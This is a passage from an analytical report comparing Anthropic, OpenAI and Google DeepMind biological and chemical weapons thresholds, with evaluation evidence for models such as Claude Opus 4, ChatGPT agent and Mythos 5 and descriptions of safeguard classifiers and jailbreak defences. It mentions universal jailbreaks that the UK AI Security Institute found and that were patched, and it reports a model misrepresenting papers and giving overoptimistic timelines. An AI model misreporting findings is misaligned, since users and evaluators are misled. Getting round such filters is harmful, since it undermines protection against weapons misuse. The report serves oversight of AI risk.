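The link to security is the best available clue to why Google DeepMind stopped defining actors by skill. Version 2.0 was the first to recommend a security level for each CCL, which required the company to consider who might steal a model. For that question, it is more useful to know that an attacker has little money than that they lack a doctorate in biology. The company also made a similar change to a cybersecurity threshold in version 2.0. The threshold had previously covered enabling "an amateur" to carry out severe attacks, but now covered cutting the cost of attacks by a factor of ten or more, and Google DeepMind explained the danger in terms of "fairly well-resourced threat actors".

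If Google DeepMind had kept the expert level, it would also have had to recommend protection against the organisations that employ such experts. Some of these, such as state programs, are also skilled at theft, so protecting against them would probably have required more than level 2. The merger removed that need, but this is not evidence that Google DeepMind made the change for that reason.

Academic qualifications may also have become less useful when Google DeepMind extended its threshold to all four kinds of weapon. A definition based on resources captures the material obstacles to a nuclear weapon, which OpenAI had emphasised, better than one based on degrees. If this was the reason, though, Google DeepMind would have done better to specify both, as Anthropic did for CB-2 in May 2026.

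Defining the actor by resources also has a practical drawback, because researchers usually select participants by training. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind considered, among other studies, a laboratory trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran with novices. To apply the result to its threshold, the company has to decide how a novice in a supplied laboratory compares with a low or medium resourced group, which may include a trained scientist but lack the equipment.

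The company's record of changes doesn't explain the choice. The section on past updates in version 3.0 lists only the numbers and dates of earlier versions. Version 3.1 describes its own changes in six entries but still gives only dates for earlier versions. It is the only revision whose changes the company has itemised, and it didn't change the definition of the actor. The GovAI researcher made a similar but broader complaint, writing that the framework "could better justify" the levels it contains.

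Version 3.1 was still the latest edition in September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed CBRN risk against both a CCL and a TCL. The next change to the actor may come with more explanation. Google DeepMind has not yet had to justify such a change under SB 53, because version 3.0 appeared a week before the bill became law and version 3.1 left the actor unchanged. The GovAI analysis points out that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the company doesn't appear to have a separate compliance framework. Any new definition of the actor would therefore probably appear in the document whose changes SB 53 requires it to justify publicly.

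## Which models triggered safeguards at the novice threshold?

Anthropic first activated its novice-threshold safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their model could help a novice make a weapon, though neither had established that it could. Their decisions therefore depended at least as much on the limits of the tests as on the wording of the thresholds.

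### Claude Opus 4

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Most of its tests were rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold because a model that fails one lacks an ability the threat requires. Rule-in tests can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they are harder to run because they usually involve measuring how much better people do with the model.

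In the most direct test of CBRN-3, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
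| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so on this trial alone Anthropic could have left it under ASL-2. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to do so, and it was right, given how small the groups were. If the margins describe the spread between participants, the average of the nine-person control group is uncertain by about four percentage points (13 divided by the square root of 9). A control average of 21 percent instead of 25 would give a ratio of 3.0, which is above 2.8.

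The trial could leave a model's status open, but it could not show that a model had reached the level of significant added risk. The control group scored 25 percent, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, which was not enough. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means a difference of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible difference was 75.

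Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic considers written plans a much weaker guide than real attempts, which also depend on materials, persistence and practical know-how that people rarely write down. Participants had two days, while CBRN-3 allows a novice up to a year. This difference could bias the result in either direction, because more time would let people with the model correct their mistakes but would also let the control group catch up.

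Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent on two long virology tasks that models had to complete on their own. A score below 50 percent would have ruled out the threshold, and a score above 80 percent would have counted towards ruling it in. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and far short of Anthropic's line of 27. A test on troubleshooting virology experiments was no longer useful because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average.

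Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, although it scored 55 and 64 percent on the virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. The other evidence supports the decision, because Sonnet 4 produced less uplift in the trial and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. However, the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

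The determination was effectively about biology, although it nominally covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons too. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results.

### What the ASL-3 protections do

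Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main addition for Opus 4, a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content in real time. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups (prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but close to the threat) and generated synthetic examples of each.

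At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Opus 4, the new safeguards blocked all of those answers. Across all the subjects tested, including cyberattacks and hate speech, the share of harmless responses rose only from 98.4 to 98.8 percent, as expected from such a narrow filter.

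Anthropic designed other parts of the package on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards, outside researchers earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic aims to reinforce the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

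These protections suit the actor in CBRN-3, a novice who needs help at many steps. Experts told Anthropic that most of the danger lies in long processes that require many exchanges with the model, so the company concentrated on jailbreaks that work repeatedly and does not aim to stop every jailbreak that works on a single question. The protections probably do less against trained people, who might need only one answer to fill a gap in their knowledge.

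Anthropic protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access, and staff computers run only approved software. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice.

Anthropic said it might withdraw the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, it now applies the equivalent CB-1 protections to new frontier models by default.

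### OpenAI's path from Medium to High

OpenAI (2024) rated its reasoning model o1 Medium in December 2024 because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In one test, 46 biologists compared answers from models without safeguards with answers from human experts. They judged o1's answer more accurate 75 percent of the time. OpenAI kept o1 below High, reasoning that making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills, which a model cannot replace.

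OpenAI had given the same Medium rating to an earlier version, o1-preview. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post about that version, asked what evidence supported the claim about laboratory skills, since OpenAI was still developing a hands-on test of those skills. The answer mattered because a Medium rating required no special safeguards, while a High rating would have delayed the release until OpenAI added some.

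OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives the next reasoning model the same CBRN rating. The *Deep research System Card*, from early 2025, covers a tool that used an early version of the o3 model to search the web and write reports. It again gives a rating of Medium, but describes OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known threats and predicts that they will cross that threshold soon.

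The same card reports that a group of outside experts thought deep research would not "fully" enable the average novice. This was a stricter test than the wording of the High threshold required, since a model can meaningfully help a novice without fully enabling them, or enable some novices but not the average one. OpenAI had other evidence for its rating, but the experts' judgment did little to show that the model was below High.

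In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that upcoming models would reach High. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, who expected some of o3's successors to reach that level. He was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know than about new ones, a concern that matches the April 2025 definition of High. OpenAI placed o3 below the threshold but had already given it early versions of the new safeguards.

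ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, followed on July 17. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. More exactly, OpenAI treated it as High while stating in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

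The scores show no obvious jump. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It did best on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, but scored below the median of 42 percent for scientists with doctorates. Its clearest advantage was in searching the literature. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required such searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, another LessWrong post, also found the agent's results similar to o3's.

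OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement looked minor alone, but that together they could put a model over the threshold. A fixed baseline year addresses the same problem. OpenAI's reasoning is a good basis for acting, though it applies nearly as well to o3 as to ChatGPT agent. The company's readiness may also have mattered, because by July it had safeguards it could apply to the whole product.

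The card describes an easily misread experiment in which OpenAI had contractors with STEM backgrounds outside biology, and some experienced testers, answer long questions about making two biological agents. They took one quiz with ordinary search tools and another with ChatGPT agent.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% ± 4.3% | 50.5% ± 7.9% |
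| Second agent | 37.8% ± 7.4% | 36.9% ± 9.7% |

The differences are small, and OpenAI concluded that access to the product had no large effect. But participants used a version with safeguards, so the result is evidence that those safeguards worked against ordinary users. It provides little evidence about what a novice could do with the model if the safeguards failed, which is what the threshold concerns.

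### What OpenAI switched on

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biological content and passes what it finds to a second model, which classifies the answer as safe or unsafe to show. In tests, the fast classifier caught 96 percent of biology-related content. On a test set that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the second model caught 84 percent of dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also bans users who seek dangerous material, may report extreme cases to the police, and planned a less restricted version for vetted scientists.

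Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched them all but acknowledged that others might exist.

The safeguards also cover a risk outside the threshold that triggered them. Before launch, OpenAI addressed the second route to misuse that its specialists had identified, in which the model helps experts make, modify and deploy known weapons. OpenAI had rated such help Medium in 2023 but gave it no level in April 2025, although it still rated help for experts with highly dangerous novel weapons Critical.

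This was sensible, but the definition of High did not require it. An outsider could hold OpenAI to protecting against novices, but would have a weaker case if a later model's filters let experts through.

OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same precautionary ground, according to the *GPT-5* system card. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* card, from 2026, describes the first of OpenAI's faster Instant models to receive High safeguards in biology and chemistry.

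### Google DeepMind's earlier warning

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is a warning, and a model can reach it without the company finding that the model has reached the CBRN level. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such intermediate category for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and handled the same uncertainty by applying the full safeguards without deciding whether the models had reached the threshold. Saying that a Gemini model has reached an alert threshold is therefore weaker than treating a model as High, as OpenAI did, even if the evidence is similar. Google DeepMind's reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon both assess the CBRN level itself.

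The choice of actor could also change the conclusions drawn from the same evidence. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent without safeguards thought it would particularly benefit graduate students, and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. OpenAI's threshold refers to novices, and help for a graduate student is weak evidence that a model would help them. The Google DeepMind wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025 referred instead to a "low-resourced actor", which could well include a graduate student with little money. ChatGPT agent would probably have come closer to that threshold than to OpenAI's, provided that its help substantially increased the student's ability to cause mass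 casualties.

### Acting before the verdict

Both companies called their decisions precautionary, meaning that they applied safeguards before they knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. The case for doing so depends on how much worse it is to leave a dangerous model unprotected than to protect a harmless one. If it were 20 times as bad (an invented figure), safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was more than 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. No existing test can reliably tell a 3 percent chance from a 10 percent one, so a developer following this reasoning will often apply safeguards without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold.

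Calling Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 "precautionary" understates its obligation. Anthropic wrote that its policy allows it to use stronger protections than it is sure a model needs. But by its own account, the policy also requires them when it has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and it had not determined this for Opus 4. Anthropic could choose when to prepare the protections, and it began work on them after releasing Sonnet 3.7. But once it had failed to rule out CBRN-3, releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have broken its rule.

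OpenAI presented its decision as a choice. NTI, the nonprofit that reviewed ChatGPT agent's safeguards, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. The praise is deserved, because proof might come only after an attack. But the approach also lets a company leave open indefinitely the question of what a model can do for a novice. If the model gets the same safeguards either way, the company is under little pressure to run the expensive trials that would settle it.

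Precaution also makes the exact definition of a novice less important for a company's strongest models. If the company cannot confidently rule out that a model could help either someone with a STEM degree or someone who has taken a single biology course, it hardly matters which of them the threshold describes. The definition still matters for smaller, cheaper models, such as Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Instant series, because companies have to decide whether these models need the safeguards.

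### The same models under other wordings

The table compares each model's verdict with the one it would probably have received under another version of the same company's policy. For models assessed under OpenAI's 2023 framework, which was its first, the comparison is with the 2025 version. Every entry in the last column is inferred. The table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, so the absence of Gemini models does not mean that none has reached an alert threshold.

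| Model | Wording in force | Verdict | Likely verdict under another wording (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3-mini | OpenAI, December 2023 | Medium | 2025 wording: below High |
| Deep research | OpenAI, December 2023 | Medium, close to High | 2025 wording: probably below High |
| o3 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Below High | 2023 wording: probably Medium |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning version | OpenAI, April 2025 | Treated as High | 2023 wording: High if OpenAI was equally cautious, otherwise Medium |
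| GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI, April 2025 | Treated as High | 2023 wording: probably the same as for ChatGPT agent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic, novice wording of October 2024 | Below the threshold, ASL-2 | 2023 wording: uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, novice wording of October 2024 | Not ruled out, ASL-3 | 2023 wording: ASL-3. CB-1: probably still not ruled out |

Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4 is easy to judge against the 2023 wording. That wording covered any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophe by spreading capabilities, and a model that might significantly help novices might also do that. The two Sonnet models are harder to judge because the 2023 wording also counted lower costs for trained people. Anthropic's CBRN-3 tests were not designed to measure this, so a model could do well on them without settling whether it met the 2023 wording.

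The change of actor mattered less for Opus 4 than the ambiguity over whether help with a single stage is enough, which Anthropic repeated in its report on the protections. Deloitte had found substantially increased risk in some parts of the acquisition process, but the model performed poorly in others. Opus 4 may therefore have crossed the threshold if help with a single stage is enough, while "not ruled out" is the better description if the help must extend from beginning to end. CB-1 requires help from beginning to end, which makes a definite finding harder to reach but would probably not have changed the safeguards.

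OpenAI removed experts from its definition of High in April 2025. This could have delayed safeguards only during the 93 days between April 15 and July 17, when ChatGPT agent received them anyway. The model most likely to have been affected was o3. Under the 2023 wording, o3 would have been High if it had enabled an expert to develop even a weak novel threat. But OpenAI's outside specialists had found that none of 34 scenarios with o1 reached High, and none of 31 with deep research, which ran on an early version of o3. The final version of o3 could have reached High, but that is unlikely. The change therefore probably delayed no safeguards, and o3 had some of the new ones for part of that period anyway.

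The models rated Medium would not have needed High safeguards under either version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had found that they gave experts help with known weapons, but neither version treated that as a trigger. If it had been one, o1 would have needed safeguards in December 2024, seven months before ChatGPT agent. The choice of actor therefore affected when OpenAI's safeguards began, but OpenAI made that choice in 2023, when it placed such help at a level that required no safeguards.

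## Has any model reached the expert or state threshold?

Anthropic has so far placed every model it has released below its upper threshold, which was first CBRN-4 and then CB-2. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, came closest. Anthropic judged it to be near the border of CB-2 and concluded that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision to place it below CB-2 depended on wording that had taken effect two weeks earlier, and Anthropic still gave the public version stronger biology filters.

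### Before Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 while CBRN-4, the threshold for state programs, was in force. It had promised stronger safeguards for any model at CBRN-4 but never wrote them, so the releases imply that it judged both models to be below the threshold.

Anthropic then assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026 under the February wording of CB-2, and placed it below the threshold because its open-ended reasoning and strategic judgment were weak. This result had few practical consequences, because Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally, citing the large increase in capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

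Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8, the first model under the May wording, using automated tests and a comparison with the stronger Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier Claude model, so Anthropic could not compare it with a stronger one and ran several trials with human participants.

### The evidence on Mythos 5

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from an exercise in planning a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Every pair used Mythos 5, so the exercise tested whether a specialist still adds anything once a team has the model, which is close to the comparison in CB-2.

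Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. This doesn't show that generalists do better, because they would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The more important finding is that the specialists had no visible advantage. But a plan written in two days may use only a small part of what a specialist knows, and the rest might be useful over months of failed experiments.

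Independent graders estimated that the pairs' plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Compared with two eight-hour days, that would be a speed-up of about 36 times. However, no pair worked without the model, so the accuracy of this figure depends on the graders' estimate.

Mythos 5 also did well on two automated tests from Dyno Therapeutics. On the RNA task, its average result beat at least three-quarters of the 57 human participants at designing sequences and nine-tenths of them at predicting how well sequences would work. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any participant's. An attacker would care more about the best design than the average one, but would need a laboratory to find out which one was best.

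On the other test, models had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. In some runs, Anthropic supplied training data that could mislead them. Several earlier Claude models did worse with these data than without them, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for dangerous abilities were also impressed, and several reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

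A trial closer to the actual threat gave more mixed results. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, planned catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps, and all five teams settled on the same broad type of agent. In a chemical trial, seven chemists using the model had significant uplift over three who had only the internet, but the model made arithmetic errors and rarely went beyond the published literature without special prompting.

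Anthropic considered two weaknesses the most disqualifying. Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and its strategic judgment was poor. It carried out plans after detecting flaws in them, gave optimistic timelines that reviewers forced it to retract, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project. These weaknesses would most hinder work on a novel weapon, where nobody has published the answer.

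Still, the team in CB-2 includes recent PhDs who could supply some of the judgment the model lacks. Anthropic observed that participants used their own expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from its speculation. It didn't distinguish between levels of expertise, but the model's weakness is much less of an obstacle if an ordinary doctorate is enough for this than if it takes one of a few hundred specialists.

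Anthropic also discounted the high scores for two general reasons. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise in both science and language models. The first is a fair reason for caution about any test, but the second is weaker here because a team with millions of dollars could hire someone who is good at using language models.

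### Would the earlier wordings have caught it?

Anthropic's verdict is defensible under the May wording, which requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist at every stage from design to deployment. Anthropic thought replacing such a specialist "may now be possible in a few areas", which does not meet that requirement.

But a model could add most of the danger without crossing this threshold. If a project needs four different specialists and a team has a 1 in 4 chance of recruiting each, its chance of recruiting all four is 1 in 256. If a model replaces three of them, the chance rises to 1 in 4, which is 64 times higher. The model would still be below CB-2 because the team would have to find the fourth specialist.

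Under the February wording, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help any threat actor with a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic came close to the first part of this wording in the Mythos 5 card, where it wrote that the unprotected model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also expected the model to help expert teams develop novel biological weapons faster and to "materially increase their chances of success". In August, Anthropic repeated that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the actor could not find elsewhere.

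The main argument on the other side is the severity condition. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how destructive the weapons in its trials would have been, and a scenario can be catastrophic without being far worse than COVID-19. A weapon far worse than COVID-19 might require the kind of original ideas that Mythos 5 rarely produced. Anthropic could also have cited its verdict on Mythos Preview, in which it treated weak scientific reasoning and judgment as disqualifying under the February wording.

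That precedent shows how Anthropic applied the wording, but the wording itself required only significant help. The critical gaps in the teams' plans don't rule out such help, since a model can help a great deal with a plan that still fails. Severity remains a real source of doubt, though it would be odd if a model that improved expert teams' chances with novel biological weapons in general gave no significant help with the worst ones. Mythos 5 therefore probably met the February wording, and Anthropic would have had trouble showing that it didn't.

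CBRN-4 gives a split result because its two sentences set different standards. All but the last verdict in the table are inferences.

| Wording | What Mythos 5 would have to do | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4, main sentence | Substantially uplift a moderately resourced state program, for example by speeding up its work | Probably crosses |
| CBRN-4, working definition | Bring a team of new PhDs close to the level of a world-class state team | Probably does not cross |
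| CB-2, February 2026 | Significantly help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Probably crosses, with severity in doubt |
| CB-2, May 2026 | Replace a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Does not cross, in Anthropic's judgment |

The filters might not have changed much if Anthropic had declared that Fable 5 reached CB-2. Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider set of biological uses when a model reaches that threshold, and it did so for Fable 5 anyway.

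Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model's weights. It kept its ASL-3 security, partly because it did not think such states were prioritizing this. If it had declared that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, it would have had to explain publicly why its security was weaker than the level it recommends to the whole industry at CB-2.

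### Fable 5's filters

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to everyone. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology. Its apps sent blocked questions to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

Anthropic said it used such broad filters because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and is hard to tell from ordinary research, and because a broad filter was quicker to build than a precise one. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for the many users who had no interest in biology.

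The blocking inconvenienced people with harmless questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that it had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update to Fable 5 that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing. Its staff had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the filter. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, help students and support doctors with clinical tasks. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so professional biologists could not yet use it for most of their research. Anthropic offers them less restricted models through a verification program.

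The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous questions the new filter catches. If 1,000 blocked questions include 20 dangerous ones (invented figures), a filter that blocks only 150 may still catch all 20, or it may miss half of them. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate. The update was probably an improvement, since almost any filter would be more precise than one that blocks nearly all of biology. But no threshold had required Anthropic to add these filters, so it had no published standard to meet when it relaxed them.

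### Later models

Anthropic has released several more models since June. The table compares its verdicts on the main ones with those discussed above. It leaves out Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic put through automated CB-2 tests.

| Model (2026) | Verdict at CB-2 | Main ground | Broader biology filters for the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Below, under the February wording | Weak open-ended reasoning and strategic judgment | No public release |
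| Opus 4.8 (May) | Below | Comparable to or weaker than Mythos Preview | No |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Below, but near the border | Few new ideas and poor judgment | Yes, as Fable 5 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Below, by implication | Weaker than Mythos 5 | No |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Below, with some uncertainty | The same weaknesses, and unreliable technical detail | Yes, as Fable 5.1 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Below | Little change from Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
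| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Below | Low feasibility scores and poor judgment of novelty | Yes, as Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5 and released it without the broader filters. By August, Opus 5 also answered the questions that Fable 5's filters blocked. This arrangement makes sense only if Opus 5 is clearly less useful to an attacker, and the RNA task doesn't show that. Anthropic called Opus 5 the previous best performer on that task when it tested the next model. Opus 5 scored highest on predictions across all sequences, while Mythos 5 led only on the most effective ones.

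A question about designing sequences that Mythos 5 is blocked from answering could therefore go to Opus 5, which did about as well on Anthropic's own test of such work. Opus 5 still had the ASL-3 filters, but they are meant for known weapons. Mythos 5's advantage may plausibly lie in longer, less structured work that a two-hour task doesn't capture. If so, the task is poor evidence about CB-2, whether a model scores high or low.

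For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the crop disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises suggest that specialists keep a small advantage when everyone has the model. They can notice technical problems that the model misses, such as a conflict between several resistance genes. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

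Anthropic also had experts rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to 3, while another gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. This is probably the most direct evidence that the models remain below CB-2, which concerns the abilities of world-leading specialists. But the chemists' ratings differed so widely that much depends on which experts Anthropic asks.

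Mythos 5.1 also occasionally misrepresented what real papers had found, and its plans did not account for practical limits such as available laboratory space and staff. However, the experts had used an earlier version without safety training, and Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version than in the final model. The experts may therefore have underrated the released model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this modestly reduced its confidence.

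Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in this area, and several of the disqualifying weaknesses remained. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the broader biology filters that Opus 5 had lacked, so these filters now cover a model in its ordinary Opus line as well as the Fable models.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) stated that Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and that biomedical research organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the new model did not reach CB-2. He quoted results from another planning exercise, in which no team's report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent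 estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

These estimates are not comparable with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, which came from a different task. The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model can't yet replace a leading specialist. But Mowshowitz reasonably complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have triggered the threshold. He also doubted that the current method would give warning before someone finds a way around the models' remaining failures.

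### A case for warning levels

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 also thought it unlikely that the model had crossed CB-2, but they found the evidence thin. The verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, including only three for chemistry. The reviewers also thought the RNA task might understate what models can do. The model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants spent two to three hours of highly paid time. Models often do better on hard tasks with larger budgets, so Anthropic could test whether a larger token budget raises the score.

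The reviewers were most concerned that no outside organisation had checked Anthropic's conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. An outside firm had run the crop disease exercise with Anthropic, and independent experts had graded the plans, but neither had reviewed the overall conclusion. By contrast, Anthropic had the research organisation METR test the model for the automation of AI research. A similar check is needed more in biology, because so much there depends on judgment and Anthropic keeps some of the details private for good reasons.

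Even honest evaluators will tend to find that models fall short of CB-2 because of a bias in the threshold itself, which a better review would not remove. Evaluators can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold only if they have evidence about a whole weapons project, which nobody can ethically carry out, but they can conclude that it hasn't if the model is weak or the evidence is uncertain at just one stage. This bias remains even as the number of weak stages shrinks.

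One proposal is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern a particular bottleneck, which evaluators would assess with measures such as how much faster a team finishes a task or how often a human has to correct the model. The company would decide in advance which results call for which safeguards. Once a model reached a level, the company would have to justify any decision not to strengthen its safeguards.

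Mythos 5 shows how this could work. If Anthropic had decided beforehand to add broader filters once generalists with a model could match specialists in a planning exercise, the June result would have triggered the filters it chose to add anyway. The same rule could have set conditions for loosening them in August. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a somewhat similar stage, since a model that helped an expert develop even a weak novel threat counted as High. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Level also sits below a main threshold, but it concerns less severe harm rather than progress on a particular bottleneck.

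Warning levels would also have problems. With only five or six teams in an exercise, chance could decide whether a model reaches one. A company could also choose triggers that its next model is unlikely to meet, or rewrite them when a model comes close. Anthropic dropped its original system of levels partly because it had found that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct steps. That is a good reason not to attach a large package of safeguards to each warning level, but a weaker objection to a few modest triggers, particularly when the company is already responding to the same evidence case by case.

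### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has not announced that any model is Critical in biology. Its September finding on Astra concerned cybersecurity, which OpenAI assesses separately, so the finding doesn't show how close Astra is to the biological threshold.

Mythos 5 would have been hard to classify under OpenAI's framework too. The model needed too much human correction to meet the Critical clause on working alone. It might still "enable" an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether improving the expert's chance of success is enough, or whether the expert must have had no realistic chance without the model. A finding of Critical would also have more serious consequences for OpenAI than a finding of CB-2 would for Anthropic, because OpenAI would have to halt the model's development. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to read "enable"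 narrowly.

Google DeepMind has had no expert threshold since it merged its two biological levels in February 2025, so it has no finding on whether a model has reached one. It uses its tests with experts to judge how much a model helps low to medium resourced actors.

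## Who gains most from AI help, according to the evidence?

Independent researchers have studied novices much more closely than trained biologists, and they have barely studied state programs. Language models help novices greatly with problems they can solve at a computer, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, the models made no clear difference to how many people finished the tasks. Trained people may make better use of the same help, but the evidence for that is thinner, and much of it comes from the companies.

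### Novices at a computer

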